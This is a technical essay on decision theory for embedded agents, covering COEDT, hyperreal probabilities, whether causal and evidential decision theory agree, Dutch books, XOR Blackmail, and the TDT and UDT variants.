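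Game theorists know the equal-payoff condition from Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria. These also have trouble with moves of probability zero, and *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) reports that Spohn called this a "technical flaw". *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) gives the repaired definition, which takes a limit of distributions that give every combination of moves a positive probability. Spohn's definition and Taylor's agree when all combinations have positive probability but can differ when some don't. Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so Spohn's definition allows the closed vault, while Taylor's doesn't.

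Taylor suspected that COEDT might have something like a folk theorem. In repeated games, folk theorems show that players can sustain almost any outcome, including very bad ones, by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. Even players with identical goals can get stuck in bad outcomes this way. But Taylor thought that in COEDT the threats perhaps can't all be as harsh as possible at once, because conditional on taking an action that never happens, an agent might be deviating and facing punishment, or it might be punishing someone else.

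*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if, for some set of punishment strategies, every player likes it at least as much as anything they could get on their own while the others carry out the punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with defection as the punishment, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet this condition. If the theorem carries over to COEDT, agents could reach many good outcomes that CDT agents can't, but they could also get stuck in many bad ones.

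In a comment on Demski's post, Taylor summed up the limitation: COEDT ensures that a conditional probability exists for each action, but other agents may behave insanely under that condition, since all of this happens with vanishing probability. Taylor wanted a stronger guarantee, roughly that as long as some agents take reasonable actions, however unlikely, no other agent should respond with an action that is worse in every possible case. Taylor thought that a similar construction, perhaps with hyperreals, might provide it. One could make insane errors infinitely less likely than sane ones, for example by giving their probabilities a higher power of ε. But someone would still have to decide which errors are sane, and this isn't obvious. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether defecting alone is a more natural mistake than defecting together depends on how similar the two players are.

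### The randomness is in the oracle, not in arithmetic

Demski described COEDT as a kind of exploration that never happens. In his description, the agent picks a random real number between 0 and 1 and explores if it is smaller than some infinitesimal. A positive real number is never that small, but one can still ask what would happen if it were. He put COEDT in the same class as modal UDT, which in effect explores if arithmetic is inconsistent. Both agents explore only in a nonstandard model.

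The comparison is helpful, but the two nonstandard cases are quite different. Modal UDT evaluates an untaken action in a model where a false statement of arithmetic is true. COEDT instead randomises over an oracle's answers. Whatever those answers are, each program follows its instructions and arithmetic is unchanged. "The agent takes the $10" isn't a logical falsehood in this setting, because the agent's program doesn't determine its action until it has the oracle's answer.

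If an ordinary deterministic program A() returns 5 without consulting an oracle, it does so whichever table is in use, so "A() returns 10" has probability zero even under a fully mixed distribution. Every term in the sequence is then 0/0, so there is no limit to take. COEDT solves the 5-and-10 problem for agents that decide by asking an oracle, but it doesn't define what would happen if a deterministic calculation had come out differently.

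The same restriction affects predictors. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's exact program, both read the same answer from the table, so the agent takes one box. This settles whether the predictor's calculation counts as the agent's own decision, but only because the construction gives identical questions identical answers. If the predictor instead reaches its forecast by asking the oracle a different question, the forecast and the choice have separate entries in the table, and errors in the two may or may not occur together. If the predictor doesn't use an oracle, its forecast can't vary with the agent's errors.

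Taylor listed several open questions in the original post. One was whether COEDT can be combined with logical uncertainty, for instance by using logical inductors. This would require adding errors to the agent's beliefs about mathematics as well as to the oracle's answers, and then specifying which errors are more likely than others. Taylor also asked whether COEDT works for infinite sets of programs, what guarantees it offers to a single agent, and whether it is vulnerable to a version of Troll Bridge, a problem that agents based on logical inductors have difficulty with.

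Demski noticed another possible weakness. A COEDT agent in a sense learns from an infinite series of agents that explore less and less, and none of them is a COEDT agent. Taylor also conceded that the nearby distributions are not themselves reflective. Demski thought someone might exploit this systematic difference to make COEDT misbehave, but he didn't construct an example.

### Reflective oracles in 2025

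Reflective oracles attracted new interest in 2025, mostly as a way for agents to predict each other without an infinite regress. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains all computable strategies and the best responses of agents who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face. This solves a problem that game theorists had worked on since 1993. But the construction doesn't help with untaken actions, because when a history has probability zero, the oracle may arbitrarily fill in what would happen next.

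One way to avoid zero probabilities is to use a broader prior. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an evidential agent whose prior covers every program that can use the oracle, with more weight on simpler programs. Because some program produces any given finite history, no finite history has probability zero, and the agent can always condition on an action. Wyeth left open what happens when learning pushes the probability of an action very close to zero.

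An example in the same post shows that the difficulty with splitting choices returns. An agent that swims very well wants to reach another island. After jumping into the water, it could swim or let itself drown. If it isn't sure it would swim, it may never jump, and so it never finds out that it would have swum. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in its own later choices does nearly as well as possible, but has since marked the proof as broken. The faulty step assumed that the agent does not underestimate the value of actions it never takes.

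The method closest to Taylor's is in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). When an agent's beliefs give an action probability zero, the paper defines the missing conditionals as limits of conditionals in distributions that rule nothing out. It then uses the same sequence as above with all the errors matched to show that mutual cooperation between twins is an equilibrium.

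Their paper also gives a reason to prefer some distributions over others. The description of a world with two copies of one program is about half as long as that of a world with two different programs of similar complexity, so a prior that favours simple descriptions favours worlds in which similar agents act alike. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues have two identical agents start with some prior probability that they are copies. Both defect at first, and every round of matching moves is further evidence that they are copies. They eventually switch to permanent cooperation if the prior probability is high enough, and otherwise defect forever. This goes further than COEDT, which does not favour either of the two kinds of error, but the prior is still over programs that use an oracle and not over false statements of arithmetic.

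For equilibria that everyone can agree on, the paper assumes a distribution q that comes from outside the agents, such as from a designer. The agent's beliefs ν are then blended with a little of q:

(1 − ε)ν + εq, with ε shrinking to zero.

In the limit, the agent uses ν for every event that has positive probability under ν, and q for everything else. Together, ν and q form a two-level lexicographic list, and q alone determines what would happen if the agent did something it never does. The twins can cooperate if q makes their moves match, but they defect if it makes them independent.

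## Would hyperreal conditionals make causal and evidential decision theory agree?

Most causal decision theorists would object to Demski's proposal because they think a conditional probability is the wrong guide to a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an agent that can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that it picked up the $1, you should suspect it had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if it had taken the $1 instead of the $100, it would simply be poorer.

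Demski answers that you can infer something about the man from the agent's choice because you don't know how the agent decided, but that an agent that knows how it is choosing learns nothing more about him from the choice itself. Its conditional and causal estimates should then match. Demski first argued this for agents that explore, and later used hyperreal probabilities to remove the need for exploration.

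### One net for both theories

The argument starts from a decision drawn as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. CDT treats the arrows as causal and cuts those that point to the action, while EDT ignores what the arrows mean and conditions on the action. The two theories can differ only if the action is evidence about its own causes.

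In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski proved that the two theories allow the same choices under four assumptions:

1. Both theories use the same net, and its causal arrows fit its probabilities.
2. The agent explores, so every action has at least some small positive probability.
3. The agent knows its own mixed strategy (the probability with which it takes each action), and the strategy still looks best given that knowledge.
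4. The action has no parent except the decision, which is the choice of a mixed strategy.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor studied the agent's temperament yesterday. Temperament affects both the contents of the opaque box and the agent's strategy, and the strategy alone determines the probabilities of the actions. An agent with the one-box strategy takes one box 99% of the time, and an agent with the two-box strategy takes both boxes 99% of the time. The opaque box is full for 90% of agents with the one-box strategy and 10% of those with the two-box strategy. An agent that doesn't know its strategy considers the two equally likely.

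| What the agent knows | Theory | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its strategy | EDT | $892,000 | $109,000 |
| Nothing about its strategy | CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| It has the one-box strategy | Both | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| It has the two-box strategy | Both | $100,000 | $101,000 |

In the top row, taking one box is strong evidence of the one-box strategy, so the chance of a full box is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. CDT uses the unconditional chance, 0.5. Once the agent knows its strategy, the action carries no further information about temperament:

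P(full | one box, strategy) = P(full | strategy) = P(full | do(one box), strategy).

Here "do" means that the action is set by intervention. The first equality holds because the action's only parent is the decision, and the second holds because the action doesn't affect what is in the box.

Taking both boxes is now worth $1,000 more under either theory, so two-boxing is the only strategy that an agent would still consider best once it knew that strategy was its own. Philosophers call this kind of argument the tickle defence, after the idea that an agent who already feels the urge to act learns nothing more from acting. Demski acknowledged that his proofs were versions of it. They make EDT agree with CDT on taking both boxes, a conclusion that many one-boxers would reject.

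### Replacing exploration with infinitesimals

CDT has a defined estimate for every action without exploring, so a causal decision theorist has little reason to accept the second assumption. Demski's later argument puts hyperreal numbers in the net's tables instead. Suppose the agent's strategy is to take both boxes every time, and that the opaque box is full for 10% of such agents. The action's table now gives "one box" an infinitesimal probability ε under this strategy. Then

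P(full | one box, always both) = 0.1ε / ε = 0.1,

which is the number CDT uses.

*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* had already suggested using limits in this way, but raised the question of how EDT would know where to add the uncertainty. In the net, the uncertainty belongs in the action's table, and putting some elsewhere can make EDT and CDT disagree. Suppose the box is full for 90% of agents whose strategy is always to take one box, and for 10% of agents whose strategy is always to take both. An agent is nearly certain that it has the one-box strategy. It gives probability ε to having the two-box strategy, and probability ε² to acting against its strategy by mistake. If it took both boxes, it would almost certainly have the two-box strategy, so EDT compares $900,000 for one box with $101,000 for both, and takes one. CDT gives the box a 90% chance of being full whichever action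 the agent takes, so it compares $900,000 with $901,000 and takes both.

If we swap ε and ε², EDT takes both boxes too. So hyperreal tables make the theories agree only if the agent's doubt about its strategy is zero or infinitely smaller than its chance of a slip.

CDT and EDT can also agree when their estimates are wrong. If the net's payoff table wrongly gives zero for the $10 bill, an agent using either theory will take the $5.

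### The other three assumptions

The requirement that both theories use the same net seems fair, since otherwise they would be solving different problems. Demski concedes that an agent with limited computing power will have inconsistent beliefs, and that its beliefs about causes may conflict with its other beliefs, but he sets such cases aside. That excludes a lot, because the agents that need logical counterfactuals are the ones still working out their own output. Someone could also deny that logical facts have a causal structure at all. As the two ways of defining the predictor's calculation show, logic alone doesn't determine whether to draw an arrow from the agent's output to the predictor's. CDT and EDT would agree within either net, but they would take one box in one net and both boxes in the other.

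The theorem would also be vacuous if no strategy still looked best to an agent that knew it was following that strategy. Demski had not proved that such a strategy always exists, and he relies on Taylor's existence proof in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* to show that an agent can know this much about itself. Philosophers have another reason to distinguish the two theories. They think a theory of rational choice should also advise agents who can't observe their own deliberation.

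Demski considers the fourth assumption the shakiest. It fails if the predictor can foresee the action itself, including any random slip, because the contents of the box then match the action even after we fix the strategy. He responds by redrawing the net so that the action causes the contents. An agent that experimented with random actions would see the contents vary with them, just as if they caused the contents. In the redrawn net, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so CDT also takes one box. This theory is CDT in Demski's wider sense, but few two-boxers would recognise it as theirs.

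A commenter on Demski's post objected using the example of two exact copies of a deterministic agent, placed far apart and given the same information. The copies' actions are perfectly correlated, but they can't cause each other, since a Bayes net can't contain loops. Demski replied that an agent should think of itself as logically controlling its perfect copy.

This works from either copy's point of view, because each can draw a net in which the other's action comes after its own. But no single net can include both arrows. A shared net would need one node for the output of their common program, with arrows to both physical movements, and we would have to count that output as the action. CDT and EDT then agree that the copies should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the agreement comes from how we drew the net, and the reply gives no rule for copies that are similar but not identical.

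### Counterfactuals that experience could correct

In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski (2018) tries to support the same conclusion without relying on the structure of a net. He starts from a requirement hardly anyone would dispute, that supposing something true should give true results. For example, supposing that 2 + 2 = 4 should lead to the mathematics we have, though supposing that 2 + 2 = 3 may lead to strange mathematics. For an agent that is still learning, he proposes that nobody should be able to systematically correct its counterfactuals. If it keeps taking an action and the results keep differing from its estimate, the estimate should change.

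His example is an unfair game of matching pennies, in which the opponent sees your move before playing. Whichever side you choose, you get 0, and in this set-up the other side would have paid 1. A CDT agent with these counterfactuals picks whichever side it least expects itself to pick, so its choices look random and its estimate for each side approaches 1/2. It actually gets 0 every time. Now add the option of not playing, worth 1/4. EDT expects 0 from playing and declines, whereas CDT keeps playing for a 1/2 that never arrives. (The post says "EDT" where the argument needs "CDT".)

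An ordinary causal decision theorist can answer that if the opponent sees the move, the opponent's reply is an effect of it, so CDT also expects 0. The example counts against CDT only if the opponent predicts the move instead of seeing it. Sam Eisenstat, whose work on logical inductors supplied the framework, would call the game an unfair environment in which no agent could do well, while Demski prefers to attribute the problem to the counterfactuals.

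The principle is also harder to enforce than it sounds. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers an agent that repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem against a perfect predictor, with $1 in the small box and possibly $10 in the big one. The agent's counterfactuals are prices in a market. Traders who use physical counterfactuals dominate the market, so when the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, it values taking one at $5 and taking both at $6. A trader who believes in logical dependence bets that taking one box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1.

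Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10. The trader gains $5 on that bet. But the $10 shows that the big box was full, so the market's estimate for taking both rises to $11, and the trader loses $5 on the other bet. If the agent takes both boxes, the trader again gains $5 and loses $5. The trader therefore can't make money, even though it is right about every action the agent takes. A conditional bet on the untaken action would have been called off, and the trader would have kept its winnings. Demski left open how to design counterfactuals that learn from experience in this way.

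### Betting against a causal decision theorist

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose money however things turn out. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski constructs one from the Death in Damascus problem. Death has predicted whether a traveller will stay in Damascus or run, and is waiting where the traveller will be. A CDT traveller chooses each option half the time and, while choosing, puts the probability of surviving at 1/2.

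1. Along with the choice, the traveller may buy a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives. It values this at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts.
2. Immediately after the choice, a bookie offers 0.5 now in return for 3 if the traveller survives. The traveller now expects to die, so it accepts.

The two payments of 3 cancel, and the traveller has lost 0.5 for certain. Knowing about the second offer in advance doesn't help, because the bookie makes it whether or not the traveller bought the first bet.

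Demski later generalised the argument to any action that has positive probability and different causal and conditional estimates. If the causal estimate is higher, the bookie sells a ticket before the decision that pays the causal estimate minus the actual payoff, but only if the agent takes that action. At that point its expected value is

P(action) × (causal estimate − conditional estimate).

During the decision, the CDT agent considers the ticket worthless because it expects the payoff to equal the causal estimate if it takes the action, and the ticket is void if it takes any other. So it sells the ticket back for less than it paid. If the conditional estimate is higher, the bookie reverses the ticket. A commenter objected that the trap fails when forced exploration is the only source of uncertainty, since the agent then sells the ticket back when it chooses normally but still holds it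 in the rare cases where it pays.

An agent that foresees selling the ticket back may also refuse to buy it. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) raise this problem for a similar scheme and design one in which the buyer knows all the rules. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money only a quarter of the time, so the average loss is $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. But at least one box always contains money, so the buyer must give at least one of them a probability of 1/2 or more of containing money. A buyer who follows CDT treats the contents as fixed, expects to gain at least $0.50 by taking that box, and so buys a box.

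The sure loss comes from an extra step, in which the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer expects that it would otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. Refusing both offers, as EDT recommends, would have lost nothing.

Causal decision theorists can reply that the buyer should choose at random. If the seller can't predict a coin flip, buying a random box makes a profit, and an EDT buyer that knows it is flipping a coin agrees. If the seller can predict the flip, Demski would redraw the net so that the contents depend on the purchase, and then CDT doesn't buy either. The scheme works against a buyer that is predictable but still treats the prediction as independent of its choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer think a good theory should handle predictable agents, since anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict what it will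 do.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) gives another argument that CDT can be led into a sure loss. It combines a new Dutch book with an earlier one, so that CDT loses on either of the main answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what to believe on waking with no memory of earlier awakenings. The paper attributes the loss to CDT letting the values of epistemically impossible outcomes influence a choice. That diagnosis is awkward for anyone who wants to use logical counterfactuals, because they concern such outcomes.

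### Agents that endorse their later choices

The other argument in Demski's second part concerns agents that approve of what they will do later. Eisenstat had proved that, under certain conditions, an agent based on a logical inductor won't wish it had taken a different sequence of actions. One condition is that the agent's estimate for the action it selects matches its estimate before it knows which action it will select. This condition holds if the agent's counterfactual estimates equal its conditional ones.

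But the condition can hold for other reasons. An agent that accurately predicts its own action meets it, and so does one whose errors happen to cancel. Demski therefore claims only that agreement between CDT and EDT is sufficient for the condition. Eisenstat's theorem covers only wishing for different actions, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent won't modify its own program. Alex Appel had a preliminary result about self-modification that used a similar condition.

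### XOR Blackmail

All these arguments concern actions that the agent has an ordinary positive probability of taking. Demski calls this a "major caveat", and it matters a great deal for logical counterfactuals because they are mostly about actions an agent won't take. The value of the bookie's ticket is proportional to the probability of the action, so no bookie can sell the ticket if that probability is zero, and the agent can lose at most an infinitesimal amount if it is infinitesimal. In a comment on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski accepts very small Dutch books as evidence of irrationality provided that they don't "vanish to infinitesimal", but they do vanish in this way for the actions that hyperreal probabilities are meant to handle.

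XOR Blackmail shows how far the theories can then diverge. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, an agent's house may have termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest blackmailer, who knows whether it does and can predict the agent, asks for $1,000 in a letter. The blackmailer sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the agent will pay on receiving it. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

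| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Agent that would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

When the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, because it expects to lose $1,000 conditional on paying, which implies no termites, and $1,000,000 conditional on refusing, which implies termites. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't remove termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, an agent that would pay loses $10,990 on average and one that would refuse loses $10,000. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier used a similar case, in which a researcher demands $100 million from a stock-trading agent, to argue that EDT doesn't always find the best action.

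The CDT agent refuses to pay and finds termites, and the EDT agent pays and finds none, just as each expected. They disagree only about the action each doesn't take, so experience can't correct either of them and no bookie can make money from the disagreement.

*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* now opens with a note that the problem doesn't fit its framework, because the arrows in the net would form a loop: the letter influences the decision, the decision determines the action, and the action determines whether the blackmailer sends the letter. The problem made Demski much less optimistic about the argument. Paying doesn't get rid of termites, but an agent that learned about causes only by experimenting could conclude that it does, because whenever it received a letter and paid, the house would be sound. Demski didn't know where the better notion of causality came from, or whether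 to trust it.

Infinitesimal probabilities can make EDT agree or disagree with CDT, even when the distributions round to the same real probabilities. Suppose an agent always refuses to pay, except for an infinitesimal chance of paying by mistake. If the blackmailer foresees even the mistakes, an agent who receives a letter pays only when there are no termites. Paying then looks $999,000 better than refusing, so EDT pays. If the blackmailer knows only the agent's strategy, it sends a refusing agent a letter only when there are termites, so a mistaken payment would add to the cost of the damage. EDT then refuses, as CDT does.

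An EDT agent whose probability of paying is exactly zero escapes the blackmail, because Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT so that it ignores actions of probability zero. They argue that self-knowledge short of this certainty doesn't protect the agent. Demski's proposal removes this escape by giving every action at least an infinitesimal probability.

Demski considered defining CDT by limits as well. It would then agree with EDT, because the two agree for agents that occasionally take every action, but he had no independent reason to require this definition. He felt that XOR Blackmail isn't a fair counterexample, because the blackmailer in effect runs a copy of the agent on a letter that may never be sent. On that view, an agent reading the letter should either decide as if it hadn't yet received it, which is updateless reasoning, or doubt that the letter is real. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* he noted that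 all his arguments for equating CDT and EDT seemed to need actions to have nonzero probability, and he gave up the view that the two are equivalent.

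## Is Timeless Decision Theory causal, and is updateless decision theory causal or evidential?

If causal and evidential decision theory can disagree about actions an agent never takes, it matters which one the agent applies to its own program. TDT is fairly clearly causal. Demski counts it as a kind of CDT because it intervenes on a causal graph as CDT does and changes only what the graph contains. He writes that UDT "could be either CDT or EDT". Its central idea is that an agent should choose from its prior, which leaves open how it should evaluate each choice.

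### How TDT works

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) explains the extra contents of the graph with an example of two pocket calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both and trust them to work, and a reliable source has told you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. You might give each answer a probability of 50%.

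In an ordinary causal graph, the two screens can be correlated only through some physical cause, such as the factory that made both calculators. Once you know the full physical state of each calculator, that correlation should disappear. The chance that Mongolia shows 669186 while Neptune shows 669168 would then be 25%, which is absurd because both calculators do the same multiplication. So Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the abstract multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. He argues that uncertainty about a calculation follows the same rules of dependence as uncertainty about a physical cause, not that numbers physically affect the world.

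TDT treats the agent's own decision as the result of another such calculation. The procedure that Yudkowsky summarised in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has three steps:

1. Draw a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations, one of which is the agent's decision.
2. Condition on what the agent knows about the initial state of its decision computation.
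3. For each possible output, cut the arrows into the decision node, set the node to that output, and calculate the expected utility.

CDT does the same surgery on the physical action. Doing it on the computation instead changes the answer whenever something else depends on that computation. The twin's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the prediction in Newcomb's problem are both downstream of the decision node, so a TDT agent cooperates with its twin and takes one box.

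The direction of the arrows matters too. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people both chew gum and die of throat abscesses, although chewing gum actually protects against abscesses:

| Chance of dying | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Doesn't have the gene | 8% | 11% |

Suppose the agent thinks it has a 10% chance of carrying the gene. TDT keeps that 10% fixed, because the gene is upstream of the decision. Its chance of dying is then 16.1% if it chews and 19.8% if it doesn't, so it chews. An EDT agent that took its own chewing as a sign of the gene would not chew. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives the general rule that the agent never revises its beliefs about the parents of its decision node, but recalculates everything downstream, including things it has already observed.

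TDT can evaluate an output that has probability zero because the surgery never divides by the probability of the decision. But the graph needs to include what the predictor would expect if the computation returned "one box". If the program actually returns "both boxes", that entry is already a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky does not specify how to calculate probabilities for uncertain computations, and suggests that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now.

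Soares and Fallenstein describe the cases the mathematician would have to work out. The agent's opponent may run the same algorithm in a different programming language or in a deliberately obscured form. Or it may match the agent's move 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, cooperating with this last opponent has an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so the agent should cooperate, but it will reach that conclusion only if its graph includes the partial dependence. The hardest cases are algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it.

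### Newcomb's problem with infinitesimals

Demski's proposal would put this information into the probabilities. Take an agent that is all but certain to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and a predictor that expects this. Here are two hyperreal distributions for it:

| What happens | Linked slips | Separate slips |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes, as predicted | 1 − ε − ε² | 1 − ε − ε² |
| Takes one box, as predicted | ε | ε² |
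| Takes one box, not predicted | ε² | ε |

With linked slips, the expected value of taking one box is

st( (ε × $1,000,000 + ε² × $0) / (ε + ε²) ) = $1,000,000.

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000, so conditioning favours taking one. With separate slips, ε and ε² swap, so taking one box is worth $0 and conditioning favours taking both. As with the banknotes, the two distributions are identical once rounded to real numbers.

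TDT's graph represents the same difference by whether an arrow runs from the decision node to the prediction. If it does, setting the node to "one box" fills the opaque box; otherwise the prediction doesn't change and the box stays empty. The infinitesimals can also represent a weaker dependence. If the predictor foresees 99% of slips, the probabilities of the two one-box rows become 0.99ε and 0.01ε, and taking one box has an expected value of $990,000.

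An agent with linked slips won't keep taking both boxes. Suppose it now almost always takes one box, and the predictor still foresees nearly all its slips. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so the agent has no reason to switch. If the slips are separate, an agent that almost always takes one box expects $1,001,000 from taking both, so it switches. The agent can therefore settle on one box only if its slips are linked, and on both boxes only if they are separate.

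Unlike the arrow, however, the infinitesimals have no direction. Suppose an agent never chews gum, and nearly all the infinitesimal probability of chewing goes to cases where it has the gene. Conditional on chewing, its chance of dying is 89%, so it refuses. The probabilities have the same pattern as the linked slips in Newcomb's problem, but TDT takes the correlation into account in Newcomb's problem and ignores it in the gum problem. To get TDT's answer about the gum, whoever assigns the probabilities has to make the slips independent of the gene once the agent knows its own initial state. Deciding that slips should correlate with predictors but not with genes is much the same as deciding which way to draw the arrow.

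### UDT 1.0 and 1.1

*Towards a New Decision Theory* does not use the graph. The agent knows its source code S and receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations. It treats the world as a program, or several possible programs, that call S. For each possible output Y, it asks how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X.

Some of the effects are direct, because any program that calls S with input X receives Y. Others are logical. A program may call a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, in which case the choice of Y affects that program as well. The agent picks the Y with the highest value of

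sum over E of P_Y(E) × U(E),

where E is a possible history of how all the programs run, and P_Y(E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition subroutine gives to that history if S returns Y.

The agent never updates on X and uses it only to find where its choice makes a difference. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100, and on tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. An agent that would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse has $100 either way. So if Omega predicts well, a UDT agent hands over the $100 even after learning that the coin landed heads. An agent that updates on the coin refuses, because at that point paying only loses it $100.

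In 2010 Dai found a flaw in this version, now known as UDT 1.0. It chooses an output only for the input it has received, and relies on logical correlations to coordinate that output with its outputs for other inputs. Suppose someone makes two copies of an agent, tells one "you are number 1" and the other "you are number 2", and pays them only if they press different buttons. Each copy has to guess what the same program does with the other number, and UDT 1.0 doesn't guarantee that their guesses are compatible. UDT 1.1 instead chooses a whole policy, such as "press A if you are number 1 and B if you are number 2". Both copies do the same calculation and break ties the same way, so they choose the same policy and each follows its own part.

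McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f, which assigns an output to every input, as

EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E).

The agent finds the best policy f* before looking at its input X, and then returns f*(X). The mathematical intuition again computes M(f, E), and UDT can be causal or evidential depending on how M(f, E) is computed.

### Two formulas for one theory

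*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* distinguishes two versions of UDT 1.1. In the notation above, they differ only in M:

- Causal UDT: M(f, E) = P(E | do(my policy is f))
- Evidential UDT: M(f, E) = P(E | my policy is f)

Causal UDT intervenes on a logical fact, whereas evidential UDT conditions on it, as Demski's proposal does. Evidential UDT must therefore assign a nonzero probability to every policy the agent might consider.

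Dai at first leaned towards the evidential version. In a 2009 discussion with Yudkowsky, Dai described TDT as "causal" and the new theory as "evidential". To evaluate a strategy T, the agent would take "S is logically equivalent to T" as a provisional axiom and recalculate its logical uncertainties. Dai thought this looked simpler and asked what advantage the causal approach had.

Yudkowsky argued for causal graphs on the grounds that there are some conclusions an agent must not draw from its own choice. An agent that always picks the best action could infer from having picked action 6 that action 6 was better than action 7. If it made that inference while still choosing, any action would look good. Cutting the arrows into the decision node blocks the inference. A hyperreal distribution can block it too, but only if the infinitesimal probability of picking action 6 doesn't go mostly to cases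 where action 6 is the best.

Soares and Fallenstein use both causal and evidential versions of UDT in one paper. Their graphical version intervenes on the algorithm's node by changing its value and propagating the change. But to maximise expected utility in a random environment, they suggest conditioning on the algorithm returning a given action, which raises the problem of conditioning on an event with probability zero.

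Scott Garrabrant has suggested classifying decision theories by three separate questions: whether the agent uses causal counterfactuals or conditional probabilities, whether it chooses from its current beliefs or from its prior, and whether it identifies itself with a physical object or with an algorithm. On this scheme, a UDT agent chooses from its prior and identifies itself with an algorithm, but the first question remains open.

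The choice matters if two agents are similar but not identical. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers agents that are too limited to follow UDT exactly, so each approximates it in its own way. Their approximations are different computations, but both derive from the ideal theory. Suppose each agent follows the ideal theory's recommendation with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and initially assigns probability 0.5 to that recommendation being "cooperate". Given that one agent cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

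| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential UDT | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| Causal UDT | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Evidential UDT cooperates. Causal UDT defects because it intervenes on its own approximation, which has no arrow to the other agent's approximation, so it treats the other agent's chance of cooperating as fixed at 50%. The post concludes that realistic agents would do better with the evidential version.

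A defender of causal UDT could have the agent intervene on the ideal theory itself, since both approximations are downstream of it. The post doubts that this is legitimate, because the agent isn't running the ideal theory. It also acknowledges uncertainty about what causation and correlation mean between logical facts, which makes it hard to be confident about either graph. The evidential version also isn't better in every problem, since many people think the causal version gives the right answer in Troll Bridge.

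### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski constructed a problem in which evidential UDT seems to make a plain mistake. The traditional example, the smoking lesion, has the same structure as the chewing gum problem, with a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. But it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, which can't be true of EDT agents if EDT tells all of them not to smoke. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* fixes this flaw in the example.

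A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Both kinds value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and will destroy all of them, whether or not they smoke. Each robot uses its own preferences to calculate what to do, but the part of it that forms beliefs has no access to those preferences and can infer them only from what the robot does.

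A CDT smoke-lover smokes, because smoking is worth 10 more whether or not the hunter comes. For an EDT robot, smoking is bad news. Suppose that every robot smokes with at least a small probability ε. Smoke-lovers can't settle on smoking freely, because smoking would then be a nearly certain sign of destruction. They also can't all smoke with probability exactly ε, because smoking would then indicate nothing and they would want to smoke. The balance is for smoke-lovers to smoke with probability 1.5ε. The probability that a robot is a smoke-lover, given that it smokes, is then

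1.5ε / (1.5ε + ε) = 0.6.

A smoke-lover expects 10 − 60 = −50 if it smokes and also −50 if it doesn't, since half of all robots are smoke-lovers.

This calculation also works if ε is infinitesimal. In Newcomb's problem someone has to choose the relative sizes of the infinitesimals, but here the balance between the robots fixes their ratio at 1.5 to 1. EDT still seems to give the wrong answer, because smoke-lovers hardly ever smoke and give up 10 units of utility for no protection.

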